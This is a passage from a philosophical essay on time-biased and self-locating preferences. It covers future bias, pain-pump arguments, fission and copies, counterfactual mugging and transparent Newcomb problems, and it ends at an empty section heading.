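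This reversal looks harmless because the patient can't act on it. Anna could act on hers by taking the $100, but on Wednesday the patient can't arrange to have had surgery the day before. Parfit thinks most of us would make the pain past if we could, and that a religious patient might pray for it, but otherwise the patient can only hope.

### How strong the bias is

Surveys support Parfit's guess that most people would share his preference. Dance of Reason (2016), a philosophy blog, reports that 73% of respondents preferred ten hours of past pain to one hour of future pain, and that 84% did when the story did not include forgetting. Anyone with this preference must count an hour of past pain as less than a tenth as bad as an hour of future pain.

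The share of people who prefer pain to be past depends a good deal on the question. Earlier results listed in *Can We Turn People Into Pain Pumps?* include about 85% in *Hedonic and Non-Hedonic Bias Toward the Future*, 62% to 70% in several other studies, and 40% to 83% across the different stories used in one study.

The evidence is mixed on whether people would give up a larger past pleasure for a smaller future one. *How Much Do We Discount Past Pleasures?*, by Greene, Latham and colleagues, found that they would. But *Memory, Anticipation, and Future Bias* cites a 2020 experiment by Lee and colleagues as evidence against this. Most of the adults and children in that experiment were future-biased when the past and future amounts were equal, but the pattern changed when the past amount was larger.

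Researchers also disagree about whether people have the bias on behalf of others. According to *Future bias in action*, Caruso, Gilbert and Wilson asked participants in 2008 how much compensation people should get for past and future events, and found a difference only when participants judged their own experiences. If that is right, the preference depends on "I" as well as "now". But in the experiments in *Preference for Past Pain* (2016), a University of Chicago dissertation, people preferred pain to be past for others too.

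### Dougherty's two pills

Dougherty argues that future bias can affect what people do by changing which insurance they want. The patient in his example dislikes risk so much that she will always accept a slightly worse average result to bring the best and worst results closer together. Someone like this might swap a lottery ticket that is equally likely to pay $0 or $20 for one that is equally likely to pay $8.90 or $10.90, even though the average payout is ten cents lower.

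Dougherty now changes the operations. The early course involves four hours of pain on Tuesday and one hour on Thursday, and the late course involves three hours on Thursday. The patient thinks the two are equally likely. On Monday, someone offers her a pill that will shorten Thursday's pain by 29 minutes if she is on the early course but lengthen it by 31 minutes if she is on the late one. On Wednesday, when she can't remember whether she had surgery the day before, she can take a second pill that will lengthen Thursday's pain by 30 minutes if she is on the early course and shorten it by 30 minutes if she is on the late one.

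The table gives the minutes of pain still to come, which are all that matter to her if she ignores past pain completely.

| Day and pills taken | Early course | Late course | Gap | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, no pill | 300 | 180 | 120 | 240 |
| Monday, first pill | 271 | 211 | 60 | 241 |
| Wednesday, first pill only | 31 | 211 | 180 | 121 |
| Wednesday, both pills | 61 | 181 | 120 | 121 |

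On Monday she is more afraid of the early course, so she takes a pill that makes it less bad but adds a minute of pain on average. By Wednesday, Tuesday's four hours no longer count for her, so she is more afraid of the late course and takes a pill that makes that one less bad and adds no pain on average. The two pills cancel out except for the extra minute, so over the week she has 301 minutes of pain instead of 300 if she gets the early course, or 181 instead of 180 if she gets the late one. The extra minute comes on Thursday, so she can't say that it was already past when she accepted it. Dougherty calls such a person a "pain pump", after the "money pump", a person whose preferences let a trader drain their money through a series of trades.

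She doesn't have to ignore past pain completely for this to work. If she gave past pain half the weight of future pain, then on Wednesday, after the first pill, the early course would count as 151 minutes and the late course as 211. The second pill would make them equal at 181. Anyone who prefers ten past hours of pain to one future hour has a far stronger bias than that.

Knowing about the second pill in advance doesn't help her. If she expects to take it, then on Monday she faces 330 minutes on the early course or 150 on the late one, and the first pill changes these to 301 and 181. If she expects to refuse it, the first pill changes 300 and 180 to 271 and 211. Either way, the first pill adds one minute on average but narrows the gap by an hour, so she wants it. On Wednesday, whether or not she took the first pill, the second narrows the gap by an hour and adds no minutes on average. Dougherty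 points out that her Monday and Wednesday selves are in a prisoner's dilemma, because both would rather she took neither pill than both, but each wants to take the one on offer.

She could avoid this if she could bind herself on Monday to refuse Wednesday's pill. Dougherty replies that someone could make a similar excuse for preferring chocolate ice cream to strawberry, strawberry to vanilla and vanilla to chocolate, and most philosophers think those preferences are irrational.

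### Is risk aversion to blame?

The patient would suffer no certain loss if she took insurance only when it was free. Dougherty is reluctant to require this of her, because the same requirement would make it irrational to buy fire insurance from a company that expects to make a profit. But paying a little for fire insurance to avoid ruin can make sense because a dollar matters more to you when you have few of them. Greene and Sullivan object in *Against Time Bias* (2015) that pain in Dougherty's case doesn't work like this, since each minute is as bad as any other.

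The argument would still fail if we changed that assumption. Suppose each minute of an operation is worse than the last. Then 31 extra minutes after three hours of surgery are much worse than 29 minutes at the end of a single hour, and the patient should refuse the first pill. She would want it only if she disliked uncertainty about her total pain for its own sake. Some people may, but that kind of risk aversion is harder to defend than buying fire insurance.

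Another possibility is that future bias and risk aversion are each acceptable but irrational together, like the three ice cream preferences. Dougherty finds this ad hoc unless someone can explain what is wrong with the combination. *Can We Turn People Into Pain Pumps?* argues that Dougherty's own argument explains this, just as clearly as the usual argument explains what is wrong with the ice cream preferences.

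The paper also describes an experiment with 100 philosophy students, of whom 75 passed the comprehension checks. At the start, 69 of the 75 preferred the late course. Then 19 took both pills, 18 took only the first, 15 took only the second and 23 took neither. The 19 who took both, about a quarter of the group, ended up with the extra minute. That is about as many as one would expect if the two choices were unrelated, so there was no sign that people avoid combining the two attitudes.

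The experiment is a poor measure of future bias, though. The paper counts the 45% who took the second pill as future-biased, but a future-biased person who doesn't mind risk has no reason to take that pill, because it leaves the average unchanged. Some of the 23 who refused both pills may have been future-biased in this way. Even so, the result suggests that fewer people are at risk from Dougherty's pills than the surveys of future bias imply.

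### Regret and sacrifice

Greene and Sullivan's argument doesn't involve risk. It starts from the principle that, if you know all the relevant facts, you may rationally avoid an option you know you will regret in favour of one you know you will never regret. By "regret" they mean only a preference that you had chosen differently. In their example, Jack wins a free meal at a French restaurant, which he can have on any night of the coming week and would enjoy equally on each. If he goes on Monday, then on Tuesday he will wish the meal were still ahead of him. The same is true of every night but the last, so he puts the meal off until then for no good reason. If the offer never expires, he can wait forever, like the agent in Lattimore and Hutter's game who never collected a reward.

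In a second case, Billy can have two cookies now or one later. Once he has eaten the two, he will wish he had chosen the later one, so avoiding regret seems to leave him with fewer cookies. Greene and Sullivan conclude that people who object to discounting the future should also give up future bias.

Bnefsi, in *Future Bias and Regret*, replies that Jack's regret is only temporary. When the week is over, all seven nights will be past and he won't care which one he chose. Billy will regret the single cookie too, because after eating it he will wish he had put it off for longer. Since he can't avoid regret, he should choose the two cookies, which he will regret less. Bnefsi notes that other critics, Dorsey and Tarsney, question whether it is always rational to avoid options one is certain to regret, or whether the resulting plans are irrational.

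The principle about regret seems to be the weak point. We often have reason to listen to a regret we foresee, because our later selves will know more or will have to live with the result. Neither reason applies to Jack's later self, who knows nothing new about the meal and complains only that it is over.

Dougherty (2015) gives a better argument in *Future-Bias and Practical Reason*, which needs neither risk aversion nor a rule about regret. It concerns trade-offs between experiences and other goods. Kauppinen's *Agency, Experience, and Future Bias* adapts one of Dougherty's cases. Tom thinks that he should give up five units of comfort this week to help others, and each hour at a soup kitchen takes away one unit. He works for five hours. But he counts past discomfort at a fifth of its original value, so at the end of his shift he seems to have given up only one unit and to owe another four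 hours. After he works those, his nine hours count as 1.8 units, and he still seems to owe 3.2. This continues until he has worked 25 hours, five times what he thought was right when he started.

Tom's mistake resembles Anna's with her bond, when she discounted her own comfort but not other people's welfare. He discounts his past discomfort but not the size of his duty, so their relative weight changes as soon as the work is done. Dougherty concludes that the exchange rate between an experience and another good must be the same before and after it.

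### What might justify the bias

An obvious defence of future bias is that we can still affect the future. Parfit replies that someone who can't prevent being tortured later today will still be very relieved when it is over. Defenders can say that emotions don't have to be right in every case. Dread makes us pay attention to pains we may be able to avoid, and if past pains troubled us as much, they would distract us. But Parfit points out that the same defence would justify caring more about the near future, because near pains are usually more urgent. Greene and Sullivan use a similar evolutionary explanation to cast doubt on the bias. They argue that if it developed because we can control only the future, our strong feeling that it is rational may just be a product of that history.

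Podgorski (2025) argues in *Rationality and Time Bias* that the nature of time doesn't do much to justify future bias either. If only the present exists, past and future pains are equally unreal. Some philosophers think the past is real and the future isn't, but that would, if anything, be a reason to care more about the past. The opposite view, that the future is real and the past isn't, would best support future bias, but almost nobody holds it.

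Kauppinen defends a limited form of the bias. On this view, if you act on a judgement of how good or bad something is, you must keep to that judgement afterwards unless you learn something new about the thing you judged. If you never act on the judgement, it may change as time passes, at least for pleasures and pains. Parfit's patient made no choice, so he may hope that his pain is past. Tom chose the five hours because of how bad they would be for him, so he must go on counting them as five hours.

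Kauppinen doesn't apply the principle to the two pills, but it seems to handle that case as well. The patient took Monday's pill because she counted Tuesday's four hours in full. On Wednesday she must still count them in full. The second pill would then widen the gap from 60 minutes to 120, so she should refuse it.

The principle has the odd consequence that what you may rationally wish depends on who made the choice. If your mother chose Thursday's short operation for you, then on Wednesday you may rationally wish that she had chosen Tuesday's longer one. If you then learn that you chose it yourself, that wish is no longer rational. Kauppinen thinks this is right, because people ought to stand by their own choices, and a sergeant can fairly tell a complaining recruit that he didn't have to sign up. That is a reasonable limit on complaints, but it is less convincing as a limit on wishing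 the operation were over, since it will hurt just as much on Thursday whoever chose the date.

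## Caring about oneself when there will be copies

When Parfit's patient woke up in hospital, he didn't know which of two patients he was, but he was certainly one and not the other. Suppose instead that a machine copies a woman exactly, including her memories, and two people walk out. Both have the same claim to be the woman who walked in. If she made a wish that morning about what would happen to "me", it could now be about either of them, and each will use "me" only for herself.

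### One unit or two

Dai gives a very short example in a comment under *Where do selfish values come from?*. A machine is about to copy an egoist, and one of the two copies will then choose between 1 unit of pleasure for herself and 2 units for the other copy. Let the egoist be Anna. Before the copying, she wants the chooser to give the 2 units away. Both copies will remember her life and carry on with her plans, so she has no reason to favour either, and 2 is more than 1. Afterwards, the chooser can have 1 unit or nothing, and she takes the 1. (Dai concludes that the egoist would want to turn herself into some other kind of agent before the copying.)

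Before the copying, Anna prefers giving to taking however she combines the two copies' pleasures. If she adds them up, giving is worth 2 to her and taking is worth 1. If she treats the copying as a lottery with an even chance of becoming either copy, the values are 1 and ½. She knows in advance that there will be a chooser, what the options will be, and that the chooser will know which copy she is. The plan "whoever gets the choice gives the 2 units away" covers everything that can happen, but the chooser still rejects it.

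She wouldn't have to be a saint to keep to it. Suppose that each copy gives the other's pleasure a fraction c of the weight she gives her own. Giving is then worth 2c to the chooser and taking is worth 1, so she gives if c is above ½. More generally, if she can have x units for herself or a larger number y for the other, she breaks the plan when

c < x/y

For a complete egoist c is 0, and she would keep her 1 unit even if the other copy could have had a million.

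Lattimore and Hutter's test of proportional weights can be applied to weights on people as well as weights on times. Call the copies A and B. After the copying, each gives itself weight 1 and the other weight c, so A's weights on A and B are (1, c) and B's are (c, 1). Both pairs can be proportional to Anna's weights before the copying only if c = 1. Anna could agree with A by favouring A in advance, but then she would disagree even more with B.

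As with exponential discounting, an indexical preference can be consistent. A person could care equally about everyone who came out of the machine that morning, and not at all about anyone else. This preference is still indexical, since a stranger with the same preference would care about a different group. But A and B belong to the same group, so they never disagree. This works only if the group stays fixed. If she cares about "everyone who will come from me", the group shrinks once she is one of the copies.

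### When both copies choose

Now give both copies the same choice at the same time.

| | The other takes 1 | The other gives 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **She takes 1** | 1 for her, 1 for the other | 3 for her, 0 for the other |
| **She gives 2** | 0 for her, 3 for the other | 2 for her, 2 for the other |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each copy is one unit better off if she takes, whatever the other does, but both are better off if both give than if both take. A causal decision theorist takes, because her choice doesn't affect the other copy's.

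An evidential decision theorist will notice that the other person in the dilemma thinks exactly as she does. Let p be the probability that the other copy makes the same choice as she does. Her expected pleasure is 2p if she gives and

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 3 = 3 − 2p

if she takes. Giving is better when p is above ¾. For two copies fresh from the machine, sitting in identical rooms with identical instructions, p should be close to 1. So an egoist who reasons in this way gives the 2 units away for purely selfish reasons, and each copy ends up with 2.

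This reasoning does nothing for Dai's original case. There the other copy has no decision to make, so the chooser's generosity can't be evidence of anything that would benefit her. She gets 0 if she gives and 1 if she takes, and CDT and EDT both tell her to take. (If she had to decide before finding out that she was the chooser, she would be betting on which copy she was, and might decide differently.)

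Similar copies can therefore still make mutually beneficial exchanges, even if each now cares only about herself. But Anna also wanted a one-way transfer, from whichever copy could help to whichever copy needed it. After the copying, no copy who could make that transfer wants to. The case with a single chooser is useful because it can't be explained as a failure to coordinate.

### The bell and the two cities

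Dai's example assumes that an egoist cares about both copies beforehand and about only one of them afterwards. In 2022 the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued, using an everyday example, that this is a real change in what a person wants. At 7 a.m. he thinks there is a 50% chance that a bell will ring at 8, and he is indifferent between stubbing his toe if it rings and stubbing it if it doesn't. At 8.01, having heard the bell, he would much rather that the Paul in the world where it didn't ring had stubbed his toe.

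One could object that only his beliefs have changed. He cared about Paul at 7 and still does, but he has found out which things are really happening to Paul.

Christiano replies with a second case. A machine duplicates him at 7 and sends the copies to two cities, and the bell will ring in only one of them. He doesn't mind which city's Paul stubs his toe until he hears the bell, and then he minds a lot. This time both Pauls are real, and he already knew that the bell would ring in only one city. In terms of a centred world (w, t, i), he has learned only which individual i he is, and nothing new about the world w.

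This suggests another objection, that he cared about himself all along but didn't know which Paul he was. Christiano therefore considers the moment before the copying, when there is only one Paul. This Paul knows where he is and what will happen, and he cares about both of the people he will become. Once the bell has rung, each of them cares overwhelmingly about himself.

The bell is only partly responsible for the change. Between 7 and 8, each copy is already partial to himself. If you ask him whether he or the other Paul should stub a toe, he can answer at once. He is indifferent between the two cities only because he doesn't know which one he is in, so for that hour the objection is correct. When the bell rings, he just learns where to apply a preference he already has. If his preferences changed, they changed when he was copied. This is easy to miss because Paul is indifferent between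 the cities both before the copying, when he cares about both people, and after it, when he cares about one but can't tell where that one is.

A determined critic can extend the objection to Christiano's earlier self, who perhaps cared only about himself and didn't know which copy he would become. Christiano finds this very unpersuasive, because he sees no reason to think there is a fact about which copy he would become. But he thinks the remaining disagreement is about words. One can say either that his preferences change, or that they stay attached to something like "the real me" and the meaning of that phrase changes.

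He is right that the plan fails either way. If Anna was merely unsure which copy she would become, giving was still the better policy for her, worth 1 unit on average rather than ½, and the chooser still abandons it. But the explanation would be different. Christiano holds that the copying changes what she cares about, whereas the critic holds that she wants the same thing throughout and abandons the policy because she has lost a gamble, like the agent in the coin bargain who sees tails. The critic's explanation is correct only if, before the copying, there is a fact about which copy she will be and she can wonder about it.

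### Is there anything to be unsure of?

One theory of personal identity would fully support the critic's position. *The Further Fact View of Personal Identity* defends the idea that identity involves more than physical and psychological continuity. On this view, if someone made a replica of a person and nobody, including the two of them, could tell which was the original, there would still be an important fact about which one was. The same would be true if a person split in two, so Anna would be one of the copies and not the other, even if she never found out which.

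Parfit used such splitting, or fission, to argue for nearly the opposite. *Do Lefty and Righty Matter More Than Lefty Alone?* (Gustafsson and Kosonen 2022) sets out his reasoning. Surgeons divide your brain and transplant each half into a different body. If only the left half survives the operation, it is plausible that you survive with it. If both halves survive, two people wake up, called Lefty and Righty. You can't be both, because they are two different people, and nothing about your relation to Lefty makes you him rather than Righty. So you are neither. But your relation to Lefty is the same as it would have been if the other transplant had failed. If that relation is as good as survival when only Lefty wakes up, the success of the other transplant can't make it worthless.

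Parfit concludes that what matters in survival is a relation he calls R, not identity. R is psychological continuity and connectedness with the right kind of cause, and you have it to both Lefty and Righty. The lecture notes *What Matters in Survival* explain that for Parfit there is no fact of the matter about which description of the case is true, though it may be best to say that neither person is you. If so, Anna isn't ignorant of anything. Schwarz makes the same point about someone who will wake up on both Mars and Venus. Anyone, even God, who tells her that she will wake up on Mars and not on Venus is lying.

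Philosophers still disagree about the argument. *Is What Matters Present in a Fission Scenario?* (Muñoz-Corcuera, 2024) defends it against Harold Noonan, who built on Eric Olson's claim that the argument is inconsistent with Parfit's own views about what exists. But Anna's case doesn't require Parfit's whole conclusion. The critic already faces a problem if there is no hidden fact about which copy Anna will be, however important identity is.

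Relation R also explains why her concern should change. Before the operation, it connects her to both people who will wake up. Afterwards, it connects Lefty to Lefty's own future but not to Righty's, and Gustafsson and Kosonen think the same holds on any plausible view of what matters in survival. They add that if Lefty and Righty face each other in a prisoner's dilemma, everyone can end up worse off than they might have been.

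In *Lewis, Perry, and What Matters*, Parfit notes that we ordinarily think of self-interest as belonging to a person, not to a person at a particular time. If R is what matters, he thinks we need a notion that also depends on the time, such as what is best "from my present point of view". Both copies' pleasures count from Anna's point of view before the copying, but only one copy's pleasures count from the chooser's.

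The blog post *fissioning in prospect and retrospect* (2010) has a milder example. Its author doesn't resent putting up with something unpleasant for the sake of a good life afterwards, even if a drug then removes the memory. But suppose the author splits into Lefty, who gets a long and flourishing life, and Righty, who gets the unpleasant experience. Beforehand, this can look like the same bargain, because R connects the author to both of them, but Righty gets nothing in return.

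### Two people all along

Lewis wanted to keep the common-sense view that identity is what matters. On his account, the two people who exist after fission both existed from the start, and they shared one body and one mind until the operation. This seems to help the critic, because if two people are already sitting in Anna's chair, each might wonder which one she is.

In *Branching and Uncertainty*, Saunders and Wallace (2008) make a proposal of this kind about quantum mechanics. On the Everett interpretation, a measurement with two possible results splits the world into branches, and each result happens in one of them. On their account of what ordinary sentences mean in such a world, speakers can't say in advance which branch is theirs, so they are uncertain about the result.

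Lewis's own view doesn't allow this. Suppose that two people, C₁ and C₂, share their lives until they split, after which C₁ soon dies and C₂ lives for many years. On Lewis's account C₁ still gets what matters, because the life he was sharing does continue. Parfit objected that it continues as the wrong person. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Survival and Identity"*, replies that C₁ could never have wanted his own survival *as opposed to* C₂'s. Before the split, one brain does the thinking for both men, so any thought that one has, the other has too. A single thought can't be a selfish wish on behalf of C₁ and also a selfish wish on behalf of C₂. They can only wish in the plural, and there are two ways to do that:

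- the weak wish: let at least one of us survive
- the strong wish: let all of us survive

Lewis thinks the weak wish is more important. He considers a kind of insurance, from a novel by Justin Leiber, that records your mind from time to time and plays the latest recording into a new body if you have a fatal accident. The person who has the accident still dies, so anyone who would be fairly content with this arrangement has mainly the weak wish.

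Neither wish supports taking the 1 unit of pleasure in Anna's case. If the wish is that at least one of the two women does well, giving is better, because it provides 2 units instead of 1. If the wish is that both do well, neither option satisfies it, because one woman gets nothing either way. Only after the split can the chooser have a thought about herself alone, and then she takes the unit. Lewis's theory thus provides the two people the critic needs, but under it neither of them can wonder "Which one am I?" until the copying is over.

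Tappenden (2008), in *Saunders and Wallace on Everett and Lewis*, also argues that inferring uncertainty from Lewis's overlapping people depends on a questionable assumption. Tappenden (2010), in *Varieties of Divergence*, allows that there could be uncertainty if the worlds were always separate and merely alike until the measurement. Each world would then have its own observer, who might not know which world she was in. That may be a reasonable way to think about quantum mechanics, but it is hard to apply to a copying machine, where one body goes in and two come out in the same world.

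### Ten years of torture or nine

On both Parfit's and Lewis's views, a person facing fission still has something reasonable to want. Ross (2014), in *Divided We Fall*, argues that no account of personal identity can reconcile fission cases with our ordinary ideas about self-interest. Noonan (2023), in *Fission, Self‑Interest and Commonsense Ethics*, describes this argument and tries to defend Lewis's view against it.

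Clive has been tortured all his life and has two options. In the first, surgeons replace half of his brain with a duplicate, and the one person who wakes up is tortured for ten more years. In the second, he splits into two people, one of whom is tortured for ten more years and the other for nine. Clive seems to have no good reason to prefer the second option, which only adds another victim.

Ross then adds coin tosses. If Clive doesn't split, a coin decides which half of his brain the surgeons keep. If he splits, a coin decides which of the two people gets the shorter sentence. Whichever of them Clive is, he then has an even chance of nine or ten years. His expected sentence is 9.5 years if he splits and 10 if he doesn't. If he cares about his own future, he therefore seems to have a reason to split, although the coin tosses don't make the extra nine years of torture a good thing.

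Noonan gives the same answer that Lewis gave to Parfit. If Clive is going to split, two people are already present, and neither can ask "Will I be the one who gets ten years?" They know that one of them will suffer for ten years and the other for nine, so neither expects 9.5 years. The coin leaves them ignorant only of which half of the brain will belong to the person who suffers longer.

This works, I think, only for someone who already accepts Lewis's claim about shared thoughts.

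It also applies only before the split. In another of Ross's cases, Lefty suffers for nine years and Righty for ten, whereas without the split one person would have suffered for ten. Ross finds it obvious that Lefty has no self-interested reason, looking back, to be glad of the split, since it only added nine years of torture. Noonan disagrees, because Lefty can now think "I would have suffered for ten years", and nine is better than ten. Noonan says that God might not count this in favour of the split, but that Lefty isn't judging from God's point of view.

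So Noonan's defence of ordinary self-interest includes the same reversal as Dai's example. Before the split, nobody present has a reason to prefer the history that Lefty has a reason to prefer afterwards. Yet Lefty is comparing the same two histories, and has learned only which person he is.

Anna's critic would also arrive at Ross's figure of 9.5 years, which comes from treating fission as a lottery over who one will turn out to be. Gustafsson and Kosonen give a reason not to value fission this way. Suppose that Lefty will live happily for 40 years and Righty for 20. The lottery is then worth an average of 30 years, so the second transplant would make things worse for you than if Lefty alone survived. Yet if Righty had been the only survivor, his 20 years would have been much better for you than death. It is odd that Righty's happy life should count against you because Lefty will live even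 longer.

Someone who believes in the further fact can accept these results. She thinks she will be just one of the two, so adding a second survivor with a shorter life lowers her expected number of years, and adding a second victim with a shorter sentence gives her a chance of a lighter punishment. Without that belief, it is hard to see why she should average over the two. The critic's objection to Christiano therefore depends on a controversial view of personal identity. Parfit and Lewis disagree about how many people there are before the split, but both allow for concern to change when it happens.

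### Someone with money to give away

Parfit (1987) describes a scanner that makes a Replica of him without destroying the original. He meets the Replica and learns that he himself is about to die. The Replica tells him not to worry, because he will look after Parfit's children and write the book Parfit had planned. This should comfort Parfit to the extent that he wanted his children to have someone like him and the book to exist, but it does much less to satisfy his wish to be there himself.

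Christiano draws a similar contrast by replacing stubbed toes with dollars. Suppose he is fairly altruistic and would use extra money to make the world better. After he and his copy have each learned from the bell which of the two cities they are in, he is still willing to pay $1 so that his copy gets $2, because the copy can spend it as well as he can and he doesn't care which of them does the good. He would have wanted the same thing before the copying.

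This altruist doesn't need correlated reasoning, and he would pay even if his copy had no chance to do anything for him. He doesn't need special loyalty to his copy either, since he would also pay for a stranger to have the money if the stranger would spend it equally well. His utility function has the form U(w), so it ranks worlds the same way in both cities, and learning which city he is in can't change that ranking. If he planned to spend the money on himself, he would be in the same position as the chooser.

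Being altruistic doesn't determine what he should want in the original case, where there is one city and the bell might not have rung. After hearing the bell, he may care only about people in the world where it rang, or he may still care about people in the world where it didn't. Christiano thinks that people's intuitions differ, and that some people's depend on whether chance or logical necessity determined if the bell rang. The copy in the other city exists and could spend the $2, but as far as anyone can tell, the people in the world where the bell didn't ring don't exist.

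## Learning which possible world is the real one

Christiano's altruist could ignore the bell when both copies existed. In the case with one city, he learns from the bell which possible worlds might be actual, and that can lead him to reject his earlier plans.

The wording of "I want things to go well in the actual world" can stay the same between 7 a.m. and 8.01, just as the wording of "I want $100 today" can stay the same overnight. At 7, Anna doesn't know which world is actual, so she wants plans that do well on average across the worlds with a bell and those without. By 8.01, only the worlds with a bell could be actual, so she ranks her options by how they turn out in those worlds.

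This is usually harmless, as with the family who gave up their picnic when it rained. It causes trouble in a few cases, mostly when somebody is predicting the agent.

### A coin that has already landed

Nesov (2009), in *Counterfactual Mugging*, imagines Omega, a completely honest being that can predict what a person would do even in situations that never occur. Omega tells you that it tossed a fair coin and that, because the coin landed tails, it is asking you for $100. Paying will bring you nothing. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, provided it had predicted that you would pay on tails.

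| Policy | Heads | Tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if asked | +$10,000 | −$100 | +$4,950 |
| Refuse if asked | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Suppose Anna learns the rules on Monday and Omega tosses the coin on Tuesday. On Monday she wants to be someone who pays. She would gladly sign the kind of contract Nesov describes, under which she loses $1,000 if she refuses. On Tuesday she sees tails, and without a contract she can now either lose $100 or lose nothing. Her plan covered exactly this situation, and she no longer wants to carry it out. (In Nesov's own version you hear about the game only after the coin has landed, so you never had an actual plan to break, only one you would have made.)

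Not every decision theory recommends paying on Monday. As abramdemski and JoshuaFox explain in *Updateless Decision Theory*, whether a causal decision theorist commits to paying depends on when Omega scans her brain. If she decides before the scan, her decision will affect what it shows, so she commits. If she decides after the scan, she refuses, even if nobody has seen the coin yet. She can therefore drop the plan without having learned anything about the toss. An evidential decision theorist who regards her choice as evidence of what Omega predicted commits to paying at any time before she sees the result, and refuses once she has seen tails. Since only seeing the coin changes her mind, EDT is the better theory to compare with UDT, which recommends paying throughout.

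Commenters on *Counterfactual Mugging* objected that there could just as easily be a "No-mega", which gives $10,000 to people who would have refused Omega. If Anna has a chance r of meeting No-mega and 1 − r of meeting Omega, paying is the better policy when 4,950 × (1 − r) is more than 10,000 × r, that is, when r is below about a third. The puzzle remains, because once Omega has appeared and the coin has landed tails, she still has the same reason to keep her money.

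The puzzle doesn't need a superhuman predictor either. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes a card game, equivalent to Nesov's case, in which Alice draws a high or a low card and may show it to Bob. Bob, who needs only a good idea of how Alice plays, then states his probability p that her card is high, and she loses p² dollars. If she always hides her card, Bob has to say ½ and she loses 25 cents every time. If she shows low cards, she loses nothing on those, but Bob can then infer that a hidden card is high, so she loses a dollar on each high card, or 50 cents on average. She should therefore plan to hide every card, yet when she is holding a low card, showing it saves her 25 cents.

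In a symmetrical version of Omega's game, Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then gives $10,000 to anyone who would have paid had it landed the other way. People who pay end up $9,900 richer for certain, and people who refuse get nothing. This version doesn't settle the matter in favour of paying, because even an egoist who follows EDT would pay in it. Her paying on heads is strong evidence that she would have paid on tails, which earns her the money. The case is like that of the two copies who each choose between taking one unit and giving two. Nesov's original game is harder because the benefit goes only one way.

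### An empty box

Christiano discusses the transparent Newcomb problem, in which Anna faces two transparent boxes. The small one contains $1,000, and the big one contains either $10,000 or nothing. She may take the contents of one or both. A very accurate predictor has put $10,000 in the big box if and only if it predicted that she would leave the small box alone whatever she saw in the big one.

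Suppose that the predictor is right 99% of the time about whether she has this policy. She has four to choose from.

| When she takes the small box | Predictor right (99%) | Predictor wrong (1%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | Full, $10,000 | Empty, $0 | $9,900 |
| Only if the big box is empty | Empty, $1,000 | Full, $10,000 | $1,090 |
| Only if the big box is full | Empty, $0 | Full, $11,000 | $110 |
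| Always | Empty, $1,000 | Full, $11,000 | $1,100 |

Never taking the small box is by far the best policy, and it would still beat always taking it if the predictor were right only 56% of the time. But if Anna sees that the big box is empty, she can leave with $1,000 or nothing. If she sees that it is full, she can leave with $11,000 or $10,000. CDT and EDT both recommend taking the extra $1,000 in either case, so someone who follows either theory and decides after looking will always take the small box and will average $1,100.

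Christiano remarks that an evidential decision theorist could avoid this problem by closing her eyes. If she can't see the big box, taking the small one is evidence that the big one is empty, so she leaves it. Assuming the predictor allows for her closed eyes, she then averages $9,900, so she should be willing to pay up to $8,800 for a blindfold. This is strange, because free information normally can't make a plan worse, since one can ignore it. Before looking, Anna would like to ignore what she will see, but she knows that she won't want to once she has seen it.

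This problem often confuses people because the predictor responds to a whole policy rather than to a single act. Abram Demski, an AI researcher, makes this point in *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, a conversation between researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and philosophers at the funder Open Philanthropy. Anna's policy includes what she would do in front of a full box, so that choice helps determine whether she ever sees one.

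### When updating is harmless

An agent updates by dropping the possibilities that an observation has ruled out and scaling up the probabilities of the rest so that they again add up to one. We can say exactly when she can do this without going back on her plan.

Let π be a policy, and let π(o) be the act it assigns to observation o. Before she has observed anything, its value to her is

V(π) = Σ p(w) × u(w, π)

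where p(w) is the probability of world w and u(w, π) is how well things go there if she has policy π. Suppose that she observes o(w) in world w, and that her payoff there depends only on what she does in response:

u(w, π) = f(w, π(o(w)))

We can then group the worlds by what she observes in them, which gives

V(π) = Σ p(o) × E(o, π(o))

where E(o, a) = Σ p(w | o) × f(w, a) is the expected value of act a once she has seen o. The sum now has a separate term for each observation, and each term depends on only one of her acts. To make the total as large as possible, she can make each term as large as possible on its own. The factor p(o) is the same for every act available after o, so it drops out. What remains is the calculation she would do after updating, so the updated choice and the planned one are the same.

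The family with the picnic meets this condition. Say they think the chance of rain is 30%, value a picnic at 10 if it's dry and 0 if it's wet, and value the museum at 5 either way. Their best plan is to picnic if it's dry and go to the museum if it rains, which is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 5 = 8.5. Nothing they do in the rain affects the first term, so they lose nothing if they wake to rain and stop thinking about dry Sundays.

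In Nesov's game, the values are

- on tails: −$100 if she pays on tails, otherwise $0
- on heads: +$10,000 if she would pay on tails, otherwise $0

The second line violates the condition because her payoff on heads depends on how she responds to an observation she makes only on tails. When she updates on tails, she drops that line, even though the act she is considering still affects it. Alice's card game violates the condition in the same way, since what she does with low cards affects what she loses with high ones.

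The transparent boxes violate the condition in two ways. Anna's payoff depends on how she would respond to a full box and how she would respond to an empty one, and her policy also affects which one she sees. So we can't sort the worlds by observation until she has chosen a policy. For example, if we call the worlds "predictor right" and "predictor wrong", the box in the first world is full under one of her policies and empty under the other three.

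AlephNeil makes much the same distinction using decision trees in *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?*. An ordinary tree has points where the player chooses and points where chance does. A player with a good memory can solve such a tree by updating and working backwards from the end, and if her payoffs add up from move to move, she can solve each decision separately. These methods can fail when the tree has a third kind of point, where the path depends on the player's strategy for some other part of the tree, even if she never reaches that part. AlephNeil pictures these points as "telepathic robots" that have no aims and can see her strategy before she acts.

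The condition is close to Lattimore and Hutter's test of proportional weights for discounting. Updating passes the equivalent test for worlds, because when Anna sees tails, the weight of every tails world doubles and their proportions stay the same. Lattimore and Hutter could ignore past times because nothing the agent does now can change past rewards. For the same reason, we can usually ignore worlds that an observation has ruled out. But Omega's prediction connects Anna's act on tails to her payoff on heads, so her choice still affects a world she has ruled out.

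In the MIRI/OP exchange, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks for a case that distinguishes an agent who updates and then evaluates policies from one who doesn't update at all, and Demski gives counterfactual mugging. Once the agent who updates learns that the coin landed tails, every policy on which she pays costs her $100 in the only world she still counts, so evaluating policies isn't enough to make her pay.

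### A change of belief or a change of preference

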